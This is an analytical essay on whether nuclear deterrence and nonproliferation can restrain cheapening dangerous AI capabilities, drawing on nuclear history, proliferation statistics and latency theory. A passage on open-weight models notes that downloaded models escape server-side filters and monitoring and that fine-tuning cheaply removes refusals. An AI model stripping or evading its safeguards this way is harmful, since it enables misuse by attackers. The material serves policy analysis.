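# How Falling Costs of Dangerous AI Capabilities Change Deterrence and Nonproliferation

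## What deterrence, nonproliferation and dangerous AI capabilities mean

Governments have tried to prevent nuclear war mainly through deterrence and nonproliferation. Deterrence discourages a government from attacking by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Nonproliferation keeps nuclear weapons from reaching more governments. Both policies developed around nuclear weapons, which are unusually difficult to build. A nuclear programme is large, slow and expensive, and it needs materials that are hard to produce. Only nine states have built nuclear weapons and kept them, so a government that wants to threaten a nuclear power, inspect its factories or bargain with it knows which state to deal with.

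Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, officials and researchers have asked whether deterrence and nonproliferation could also restrain artificial intelligence (AI). They worry in large part about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the term more broadly to include harm from AI systems that malfunction or act against human intentions. Deterrence and nonproliferation were designed for a handful of governments with costly programmes, whereas a dangerous AI capability starts out in a few laboratories, becomes cheaper, and ends up in a computer file that anyone who has it can copy.

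Researchers disagree about how far the nuclear comparison fails. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, an inspection agency and at times military confrontation. They argue that it was still partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no physical bottleneck of that kind. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) do see a bottleneck, because an advanced AI model requires specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. The two positions overlap because chips limit who can build a new model much more than who can use a copy of it, and Klyman and Piliero themselves think it next to impossible to stop a finished model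 from spreading.

### Deterrence

In deterrence, one actor, the defender, tries to dissuade another, the challenger, from an unwanted action. Deterrence aims to preserve the status quo, while scholars call threats meant to change it compellence. Fuhrmann distinguishes two ways to deter in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Home security systems do this, as does Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system that has intercepted rockets from Gaza since 2011. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens to penalise whoever commits it, as speeding fines do. In October 1994, when Iraq massed troops near Kuwait's border, US Secretary of State Warren Christopher warned that a second invasion would bring a "horrendous price".

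Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it, just as a speeding fine requires a number plate. Defense doesn't depend on attribution, since Iron Dome can stop a rocket without anyone knowing who fired it. Attribution was rarely the main difficulty between states with missiles and armies, but it often is in cyberspace. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes offensive cyber capabilities as relatively cheap and easy to deny.

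Successful deterrence has three requirements, according to Fuhrmann:

- The defender must be able to deny the challenger its gains or to impose costs on it.
- There must be some chance, above zero, that the defender would carry out the threat.
- The challenger must believe that it will escape the punishment if it holds back.

Scholars often leave the last of these unstated. The economist Thomas Schelling described it as the unspoken part of every threat: "And if you stop I won't."

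A little algebra shows how the requirements fit together. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability *s* and bring a gain *G*, and that punishment would cost the attacker *C*. The attacker expects punishment with probability *p* after attacking, and with probability *r* even after holding back. Attacking then pays only if

*sG* > (*p* − *r*)*C*

Denial deters by lowering *s* on the left side of the inequality, and the threat of punishment deters by raising the right side. A very large *C* can make up for a small *p*, which is why a threat of nuclear retaliation may deter even when it is unlikely to be carried out. But if *r* is as large as *p*, the right side is zero and no punishment deters, however severe. Poor attribution lowers *p* when the defender cannot find the culprit, and raises *r* when the defender is apt to blame an innocent party. The inequality also assumes an attacker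 who weighs gains against losses and has something to lose. For someone who expects to die in the attack, *C* may be close to zero.

The power to punish is not enough by itself to deter an attack. Argentina tried to take the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann attributes such failures to a lack of credibility. A nuclear strike would do heavy political damage to the country that launched it, so a challenger can easily dismiss the threat of one over distant islands.

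### Nonproliferation

Deterrence concerns what actors do with a weapon, while nonproliferation covers all efforts to keep a weapon or capability from reaching more actors. Proliferation drivers are factors that make an actor either more able (supply) or more willing (demand) to acquire the weapon. *International security*, an overview of research on nuclear proliferation, lists security, status, cost, technical capabilities and domestic considerations as the explanations that scholars have used most. Technical capability is a supply factor and status is a demand factor. Cost is both, because a high price can make a weapon unaffordable or just not worth the money.

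Policy divides in the same way. Supply-side measures restrict materials, equipment and know-how, while demand-side measures work on motives, for example through an alliance that makes a state feel safe without a bomb. Researchers disagree about which side matters more. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology and found that states better able to produce nuclear weapons were more likely to do so. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used the history of the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, to argue that even developing countries may now be technically able to make a weapon in secret, and that if so, institutions that only control technology will be inadequate. The disagreement matters for AI because falling costs affect supply first. They can give the means to attack to people who already have a reason,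 but they give few people a new reason.

Nonproliferation law has addressed non-state actors as well as governments since 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* in response to the danger that terrorists might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes companies as well as criminals. It places the duties on governments, which must outlaw the acquisition of such weapons by non-state actors, account for and guard dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. These are mostly supply-side measures, and they apply to materials, equipment and technology that appear in treaties or on national control lists. An AI model would be covered only if a treaty or control list included it.

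### How developers build, run and share AI models

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer trains a model by running enormous numbers of examples through the network, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on selected data, which takes much less computation.

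Running a finished model is called inference, and it is separate from training. A user submits a request and the model computes an answer from weights that are already fixed. Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Extra compute during inference can improve the answers, because the model can work through intermediate steps first. Two actors with identical weights may therefore get different results if one has a data centre and the other a laptop.

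All that spending produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever obtains the file avoids the cost of making it. A laboratory that gives away its weights, or has them stolen, still has its own copy, whereas a state that gives away a bomb has one fewer.

Developers choose how much access to allow to their models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and give users access through an application or a programming interface, which sometimes allows fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The term "open source" usually means that more is released, including the training code and data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold.

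Whether a developer releases a model's weights largely determines what safeguards can do. Safeguards are measures that keep an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use the system. In deterrence terms, refusals and filters are a form of denial, while monitoring can help with attribution. Once someone downloads a model, the filters and monitoring no longer apply because they run on the developer's servers, and further fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Klyman and Piliero call the removal of common guardrails easy and inexpensive. Developers can make it harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's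 useful abilities. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which hinders casual users but doesn't stop a determined user who has stored the file elsewhere.

AI safeguards also lack a physical threshold that separates peaceful from dangerous use, because the same model that helps a chemist find a new drug could help someone else make a nerve toxin. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem because they can watch for uranium enriched to bomb grade, which a country doesn't need to run reactors for electricity.

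Proposals for AI nonproliferation therefore target chips, model weights and safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner attributes the clearest version to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that could be catastrophically misused, and require technical barriers to misuse. Toner doubts that supply controls, which restrict inputs such as chips, weights or physical materials, can hold for long. Her reason depends on two kinds of threshold.

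### Capability thresholds and cost thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of performance at which an AI system meaningfully helps someone cause a particular serious harm. AI companies build their safety policies around these thresholds and commit to stronger protections once a model reaches one. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A cost threshold is the minimum money, skill and time an actor needs to obtain a given capability.

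The capability threshold can stay where it is for years. How much help a novice needs to break into a power grid depends on the grid and the novice, and a better model on the market changes neither. Only better defences raise the level. The cost threshold has no such anchor. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write performance as a function of the money a developer invests in training compute:

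*performance* = *f*(*investment*)

Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each computation, so *f* rises over time and the investment needed for a given level of performance falls. For example, the cost of training one standard image classifier dropped from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

In this model, performance is a technical measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting text. A capability is something an AI system can do in the world, such as writing working code, and capabilities may appear abruptly as performance improves. Developers can therefore forecast the cost of reaching a given level of performance more easily than they can predict which level will be dangerous.

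Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed capability. A government concerned about the most advanced systems can watch a few very expensive projects, but one concerned about a particular capability has to watch everyone who can afford it, and that group keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept dropping. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

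Releasing a model's weights openly cuts the cost of its capabilities at once, from the price of training a model to the price of running one. But the cost threshold for an AI capability covers only part of what an attack requires. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that a biological attack still takes materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work. AI may lower the information barrier without lowering the others.

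### Four kinds of actor

As the cost of a dangerous capability falls, different actors become able to afford it at different times. Leading states and laboratories get it first because they can pay for the largest training runs. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first among these actors, with a possible exception for specialised biological models that need little compute. Companies do most of this work. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine learning models, while governments built two. A private laboratory is a non-state actor under the UN definition, but it has offices, investors and a regulator, so law and threats can influence it much as they can influence a government.

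Other states cannot afford to develop the most advanced models, but they have budgets, universities and intelligence services. They can train a comparable model later, adapt an open-weight one or try to steal a closed one. They also have territory and leaders that a defender can threaten if it can trace an attack to them.

Organised groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations, have money and some skilled members but no state apparatus. Their aims differ greatly. A ransomware gang, which locks its victims' data and charges them for the key, needs those victims to survive and pay, whereas a terrorist organisation may want to kill as many people as possible.

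Small cells and individuals will rarely train an advanced model, so they depend on one that somebody else has built, which they either download or use through a company's service. They usually lack expertise, which a capable model may supply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes an expert's warning that AI could let non-experts create existing weapons and help experts create more novel ones.

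These types of actor overlap. A government can pay or shelter a criminal group and then deny any connection. Resolution 1540 forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but enforcing that rule against a state still requires proof of the link.

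## Why nuclear weapons became easier to build but spread slowly

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That month, in *The President's News Conference*, US President John F. Kennedy (1963) warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might have to deal with as many as 25. Since then only China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built the bomb, and South Africa has dismantled its six weapons, which leaves nine nuclear states.

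Kennedy was relying on a secret memo that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had written a month earlier. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that McNamara expected eight more states to be able to acquire the bomb by 1973. McNamara thought many others might follow because the cost "may come down by a factor of 2 to 5 times". Of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built a bomb, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

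McNamara was right that the bomb was getting easier to build. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two small weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year after that. Uranium, once scarce, had become much easier to buy. But a programme making 15 to 30 weapons a year would need $600–700 million before its first test.

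McNamara's memo rated each country's motivation to build nuclear weapons, but the public forecast left this out. He rated Canada's motivation "very low", although it was only one or two years from being able to test a weapon. Egypt's was "moderate to high", but Egypt was more than ten years from a test. The CIA's analysts also named eight countries that could afford a bomb within a decade, and believed that only China had started on one. They expected political and military considerations to matter more than wealth or technical skill.

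Even so, pessimism about proliferation lasted for years. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build the bomb once it was able to, as Robichaud recounts in *Asterisk* magazine. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. According to Lavoy, US intelligence analysts did not decide until 1985 that the incentives in developing countries had been weaker than they once thought. They added that almost every change over the previous decade had increased the burden of developing a bomb or reduced the benefit of having one. Since the technology was getting cheaper over the same period, the added burden must have been largely political.

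### Enrichment, industry and foreign help

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7% to around 90%. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall. The Americans largely abandoned this method during the Second World War, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012). It became practical after the war, when German and Austrian scientists worked on it in the Soviet Union.

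US officials soon recognized that small, cheap enrichment plants could help more countries build nuclear weapons. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a secret study by the contractor that ran the government's enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, concluded that every non-nuclear country it considered could feasibly use centrifuges to get a bomb. A highly industrial country would need no outside help, a less developed one would import some of the hardware, and one with little industry would have to buy nearly everything and hire foreign advisers. A plant big enough for about one weapon a year would cost $43.5 million to build and $4.5 million a year to run, and better machines might cut those costs by as much as 75%.

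A country's industrial base also determined how long it would need. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, summarises estimates by the contractor Union Carbide as about five years for a country like Sweden and six and a half for one like Brazil. In a company study, Union Carbide analysts judged that even Cuba could do it within eight years with a larger nation's help.

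Several countries did get such help. Centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea, partly through a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Governments have also supplied sensitive technology deliberately. Kroenig, whose data linked such transfers to weapons programmes, argues that suppliers are motivated more by the balance of power than by money, according to a description by the IGERT research-training programme. In this account, a supplier with little power over the buyer loses less when the buyer gets a bomb, and it gains if the two share an enemy.

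The effect of peaceful nuclear assistance is more disputed. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined technical aid given since 1972 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They found that countries that received aid related to making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian power also discourages weapons programmes, because it makes a secret programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both can be right, since the same reactor adds to a country's technical ability and to its dependence on foreign suppliers.

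### Kemp's study of the gas centrifuge

Much of nonproliferation policy assumes that most countries can build a bomb only if they can import the equipment. Kemp's 2014 study tested this assumption by examining 21 centrifuge programmes. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, Kemp described speaking to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp also used studies that the US and British governments had once kept secret.

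Kemp concluded that technology was a barrier in the 1950s but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge had hardly changed since the 1960s, but ordinary manufacturing had become good enough to make it. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the study, fourteen countries succeeded with so few people and such modest tools that many or most developing countries could arguably do the same today.

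Uranium enrichment plants became far smaller. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. According to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fitted in a school cafeteria and produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. That suggests a much bigger drop than McNamara expected, since the $43.5 million plant of 1964 would cost over $300 million in 2014 prices. The comparison is rough because the older figure also covers preparing the uranium and machining the metal. Neither figure includes designing and testing a weapon.

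The country histories led Kemp to doubt that today's export controls would have stopped most of these programmes. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help. When a state makes its own parts, customs officers have no shipments of them to seize. Sweden and Italy both developed centrifuges independently but never built weapons. The National Security Archive has documented that Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm in 1954 and that US occupation authorities refused to allow the sale. Decades later, Brazil was enriching uranium with its own centrifuges.

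Kemp doesn't propose abolishing export controls, which make high-performance centrifuges harder to build, obstruct other routes to a bomb, and force a state to spend time solving problems that a supplier would have solved for it. But if nearly any state can eventually build a basic plant, and a small plant is hard to detect, controls do little more than delay a bomb. Kemp therefore wants governments to address states' motives by reducing the threats that make them want a bomb and by making sure leaders who seek one are despised instead of admired.

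Other specialists read the same history differently. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* identifies Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the main countries of concern and says none of them could make centrifuges unaided. All four shopped abroad, often illegally. Iraq's record weakens Kemp's possible reply that buying was merely quicker than learning. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraqi engineers started in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design, and by early 1988 they were struggling to make the parts and run the test machines. A German company then became a key supplier. Kemp may therefore be right about most states but too pessimistic about controls on the few that governments fear. Even in Iraq, however, some supplies got past the controls, and Albright, speaking at the Wilson Center, credited the programme's undoing to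 the 1991 Gulf War rather than to inspectors or export controls.

Bad management stopped some states that had money and access to technology. Kemp concedes this for Libya and possibly Iraq, where political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have been the limit. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, makes it the main explanation. Hymans found that successful weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later, even though the technology was older and better understood by then. Hymans blames rulers who bullied their scientists, demanded quick results and promoted people for loyalty. International pressure surely slowed the later projects too, and the two causes are hard to separate with so few cases. Still, besides a design and a budget, a state clearly needed an organisation that could keep hundreds of specialists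 working together for a decade.

### Why states want the bomb

Research on demand usually starts from Sagan (1996), *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, which sets out three models of how governments decide.

In the security model, a state builds the bomb because it faces a serious threat it can't meet otherwise, and each new arsenal threatens another state. The Soviet Union built its bomb in response to the United States, China in response to both, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India. This is the simplest explanation, and it fits most of the nuclear states. It explains less well why some threatened countries never built a bomb, and why others built one when they did. China tested its first weapon in 1964 and India didn't test until 1974, although Lavoy judges that a crash programme could have produced an Indian device a few years earlier.

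In Sagan's domestic politics model, governments pursue a bomb because it benefits insiders such as nuclear scientists who want funding, officers who want a new weapon or politicians who want votes. Sagan interprets India's test this way, since the explosion brought Prime Minister Indira Gandhi a surge of public support when she was facing strikes and falling popularity.

In the norms model, a nuclear weapon is a symbol. To France, it represented great-power status. Sagan argues that after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, giving up the bomb could also win a country respect, and that this helped persuade Ukraine to surrender the Soviet weapons left on its soil after 1991. But Ukraine also received economic and security assistance in return, so a bargain explains its decision about as well as a norm does. Most of the famous cases also fit more than one explanation, which is one reason political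 scientists turned to statistics.

### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, used data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They followed each country through three possible steps: exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. One of their methods was a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it hasn't done so already. In a simple form,

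*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk at time *t*, *x* is some trait of the country, and *β* measures how strongly that trait matters. If *x* is 1 for countries with a long-running military rival and 0 for the rest, and e^*β* is 2, a rival doubles the yearly risk.

Singh and Way found that rivalries, frequent military disputes and industrial capacity raised the risk of proliferation, while an alliance with a nuclear power and openness to trade lowered it. Economic growth made poor countries more likely to seek a bomb, presumably because they could now afford it, but the effect faded and then reversed as countries became rich.

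*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) covers 1939 to 1992 and separates the decision to start a programme from success in getting a weapon. It measures technical ability by counting how many of seven ingredients a country had, including uranium deposits, suitable engineers and enough electricity. Security concerns and technical ability both helped to predict which states started programmes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, but this may be because states that never wanted a bomb were the quickest to sign. Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation in the world as a whole.

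All of these estimates rest on very few events, because only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon. With so few events and dozens of candidate explanations, a model can fit the past closely by accident. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) checked for this with cross-validation, which means estimating a model on one part of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest. The standard variables did not explain the existing pattern well or give reliable predictions.

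Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) estimated models on a moving window of years, tested each one on other periods, and found that the drivers of proliferation had changed over time. Most earlier studies had assumed that the same factors mattered equally in 1945 and in 2010. Broad conclusions are less affected by this change than exact ones. Industrialized states that face a threat and have no protector are the most likely to want a bomb, but nobody has an equation that predicts which state will want one next. A formula drawn from the nuclear record would be a weak basis for predicting who will misuse AI.

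### How governments made the bomb less attractive

The United States, Britain, their rival the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). It took effect in 1970. Under the bargain, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, accepted IAEA inspections and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

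At first, many of the states that mattered most stayed out of the treaty, including France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". India's nuclear explosion in 1974 prompted exporting countries to draw up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on voluntary rules for sensitive exports. Treaty membership rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975 and has since reached 191.

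Alliances reduced countries' need for their own bombs. The United States repeatedly promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that didn't have them. These promises had to be believable. In 1963, CIA analysts warned that West German interest in a bomb would rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. A protector can also press an ally not to build a bomb by threatening to withdraw its protection. The Soviet Union forbade some of its allies to build one, and McNamara's table has the words "USSR prohibits" beside East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland.

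Sanctions worked mostly as a deterrent. The UN's sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea had mixed results, but states that depended more on trade had reason to avoid sanctions by not seeking nuclear weapons. Kemp gives a similar explanation for why most countries that could build a bomb did not. They faced no pressing threat, and good relations with the United States and its partners were worth more to them.

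Inspections caught cheats and also reassured states about their neighbours. Under the basic agreement, the IAEA checks only the sites a government declares, which allowed Iraq to hide a weapons programme until 1991. The IAEA then wrote a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, but it applies only to the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. Uncertainty about others makes cheating more tempting. Kaplow found in data from 1968 to 2010 that treaty members were more likely to pursue weapons after a series of recent violations by others. Such violations have been fairly rare. Jenkins, writing after Kemp's study, counted nine states that had done secret nuclear work, or been suspected of it, after joining the treaty. Most gave up early. The main exception is North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb.

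A few governments used force against nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In 1963 and 1964 US officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and raised the idea of a joint strike with Moscow, which declined. They dropped the idea because their intelligence had gaps and the risk of a wider war was high. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a weak state with a powerful enemy wants a bomb most, but that the enemy may strike before the bomb is ready unless an ally protects the weak state.

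The NPT also made acquiring nuclear weapons less respectable, a change closely tied to the taboo against using them. Robichaud thinks this norm may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. The claim is hard to test because most states that respected the norm also had allies, trade and inspectors to consider.

### Which restraints need an actor with something to lose

Robichaud draws a hopeful lesson for AI from this history, that a powerful technology doesn't have to spread just because it can. The lesson applies to AI only to the extent that the same restraints do, and most of them depended on features that states have and small groups often lack.

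| Restraint | What it needs from the actor | Actors other than states that it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | An enemy it fears and an ally willing to defend it | Almost none |
| Sanctions | Trade or assets, and a future in which to miss them | Companies, some criminal groups |
| Inspections | Known sites and a government that admits inspectors | Companies with laboratories or data centres |
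| Military strike | A target in a known place with a known owner | Groups with fixed bases |
| Export controls | Need for a scarce input | Anyone who has to buy it |
| Difficulty of running a large project | A large project to run | Anyone who has to build the capability |

Of these restraints, only export controls and the difficulty of the project work against someone who has no territory, no allies and no wish to survive. They are also the restraints that falling costs weaken. Kemp's centrifuge shows how export controls weakened over a few decades. Managing a nuclear project stayed difficult for longer, because every new nuclear state had to assemble its own scientists and keep them working. With AI, one company can do that work and others can copy the result. A group that downloads a finished model skips the stage at which Libya failed, though it may still have to organise the attack itself.

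The number of capable actors also matters. If *n* actors can do something and a share *q* of them choose to, the expected number who do it is *nq*. This comes to ten for 30 capable states if a third are willing, and also for a million capable individuals if one in 100,000 is willing. Diplomats could keep *q* low among states by offering one government a security guarantee and threatening another with sanctions. They can't negotiate with a million people, most of whom have no harmful plans and whose names they don't know.

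## Nuclear latency and what an AI equivalent would be

Political scientists say a state has nuclear latency when it has the technology to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Some governments have used this position as a threat. In March 1977, Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned that an attack on his country would lead it to build a nuclear bomb. He said that whether it had to start building one depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium, but no weapon.

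Fuhrmann tells Kukoč's story in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* and develops a theory of when such threats work. If the theory is right, a world in which many states could build a bomb can still be fairly stable. Whether this applies to dangerous AI capabilities depends on whether developing them involves anything like the long, visible process of getting from a civilian nuclear programme to a bomb.

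### Counting the states that could build a bomb

Latency is a matter of degree. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) describes a spectrum that runs from a uranium mine and a research reactor up to large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles. Researchers who count latent states therefore have to choose a cutoff. Fuhrmann counts countries with plants that enrich uranium or that reprocess used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. A country with only nuclear power stations doesn't qualify, because it can't make fissile material.

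Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counted about 250 such sites in 33 countries, from small laboratories to commercial plants. Only ten of those countries built a bomb. Lodgaard, reviewing the book, reports that between 1939 and 2012 another ten reached full latency (the ability to make enough material for at least one bomb), while thirteen reached only partial latency (gram quantities in a laboratory). In almost every year there were more latent states than armed ones. The count may miss recent secret plants, but declassified intelligence makes it more reliable for earlier decades.

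A working plant puts a state years ahead. By one count that Fuhrmann uses, eighteen countries pursued centrifuges and seven succeeded, taking fifteen years on average to reach a large-scale plant. Iran took 21. (Kemp, who was interested in small and basic plants, counted fourteen successes.)

An active plant also draws other governments' attention. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium were about equally close to a bomb, but only Argentina was working on fissile material. Foreign governments worried about Argentina, while Fuhrmann found no sign that anyone worried about Belgium.

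### How an unarmed programme can deter

In what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a bomb if another state acts against it. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, tried this in 1961, promising to get atomic weapons "at any costs" if Israel built them. The only punishment is that one more country will have the bomb, so the threat is fairly believable but also fairly mild.

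Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, because the state threatens to build a bomb and then use it. The threat can be implicit. US intelligence analysts judged in 1999 that Japan could make at least a crude bomb within a year, and that ability might be enough to make China or North Korea cautious in a serious crisis.

Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals not knowing whether a state already has a weapon. Before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the US-backed coalition, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device. The coalition attacked anyway, and Iraq turned out to have none.

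The basic condition for an attack to pay, *sG* > (*p* − *r*)*C*, needs only one change to show why all this is harder than deterring with a finished bomb. Here *p* is the chance that the latent state builds or uses a bomb after an attack, and *r* is the chance that it does so anyway. But the punishment now arrives only after *T* years, and people care less about distant costs. If each year of delay multiplies a cost by a factor *δ*, which is less than one, attacking pays when

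*sG* > *δ*^*T* × (*p* − *r*)*C*

With *δ* at 0.8 and the bomb five years away, the threat has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. Delay also gives the attacker time to wreck the programme or conquer the country, which lowers *p*. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union took Poland in little more than a month, and Fuhrmann doubts that any state without nuclear weapons today could build a bomb in time to stop a conquest that fast.

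Delay is one of three obstacles in the theory. The second is that rivals may doubt a government would build a bomb over a minor quarrel, because a bomb is expensive, brings sanctions and is hard to give up. The third is that the threat can backfire, because a rival that expects a bomb has a reason to strike early or build its own. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants.

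Fuhrmann proposes three remedies:

- The state needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. This shortens *T*. Such plants are also expensive and unpopular abroad, so building one shows that the government is serious, and several scattered plants are hard to destroy.
- The stakes must be high, which raises *p*. Nobody would expect Japan to go nuclear because Russian planes briefly entered its airspace, as they did in 2006.
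- The state should show restraint, for instance by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitting inspectors and avoiding explosives work that has no civilian use. Restraint keeps *r* low.

Deterrence by proliferation can't work unless a state shows restraint, because a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects the state to build the bomb anyway. But the better the state reassures others that it is unarmed, the less it can gain from their doubts about whether it already has a bomb.

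### What the tests found

To test the theory, Fuhrmann had to separate restrained programmes from unrestrained ones. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025), a programme counts as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build a bomb, don't intend to turn back, and give the project high priority with broad support at home. The American wartime bomb project is the standard example.

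*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024), the statistical chapter of the book, covers fatal military disputes, international crises, agreement on foreign policy, and the number of US troops a country hosts. The test Fuhrmann has described in most detail, on foreign policy agreement, uses pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and measures agreement by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. It uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a pair's agreement after one rival became latent and subtracts the change in comparable pairs over the same years. When the newly latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years. When its programme was unrestrained, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

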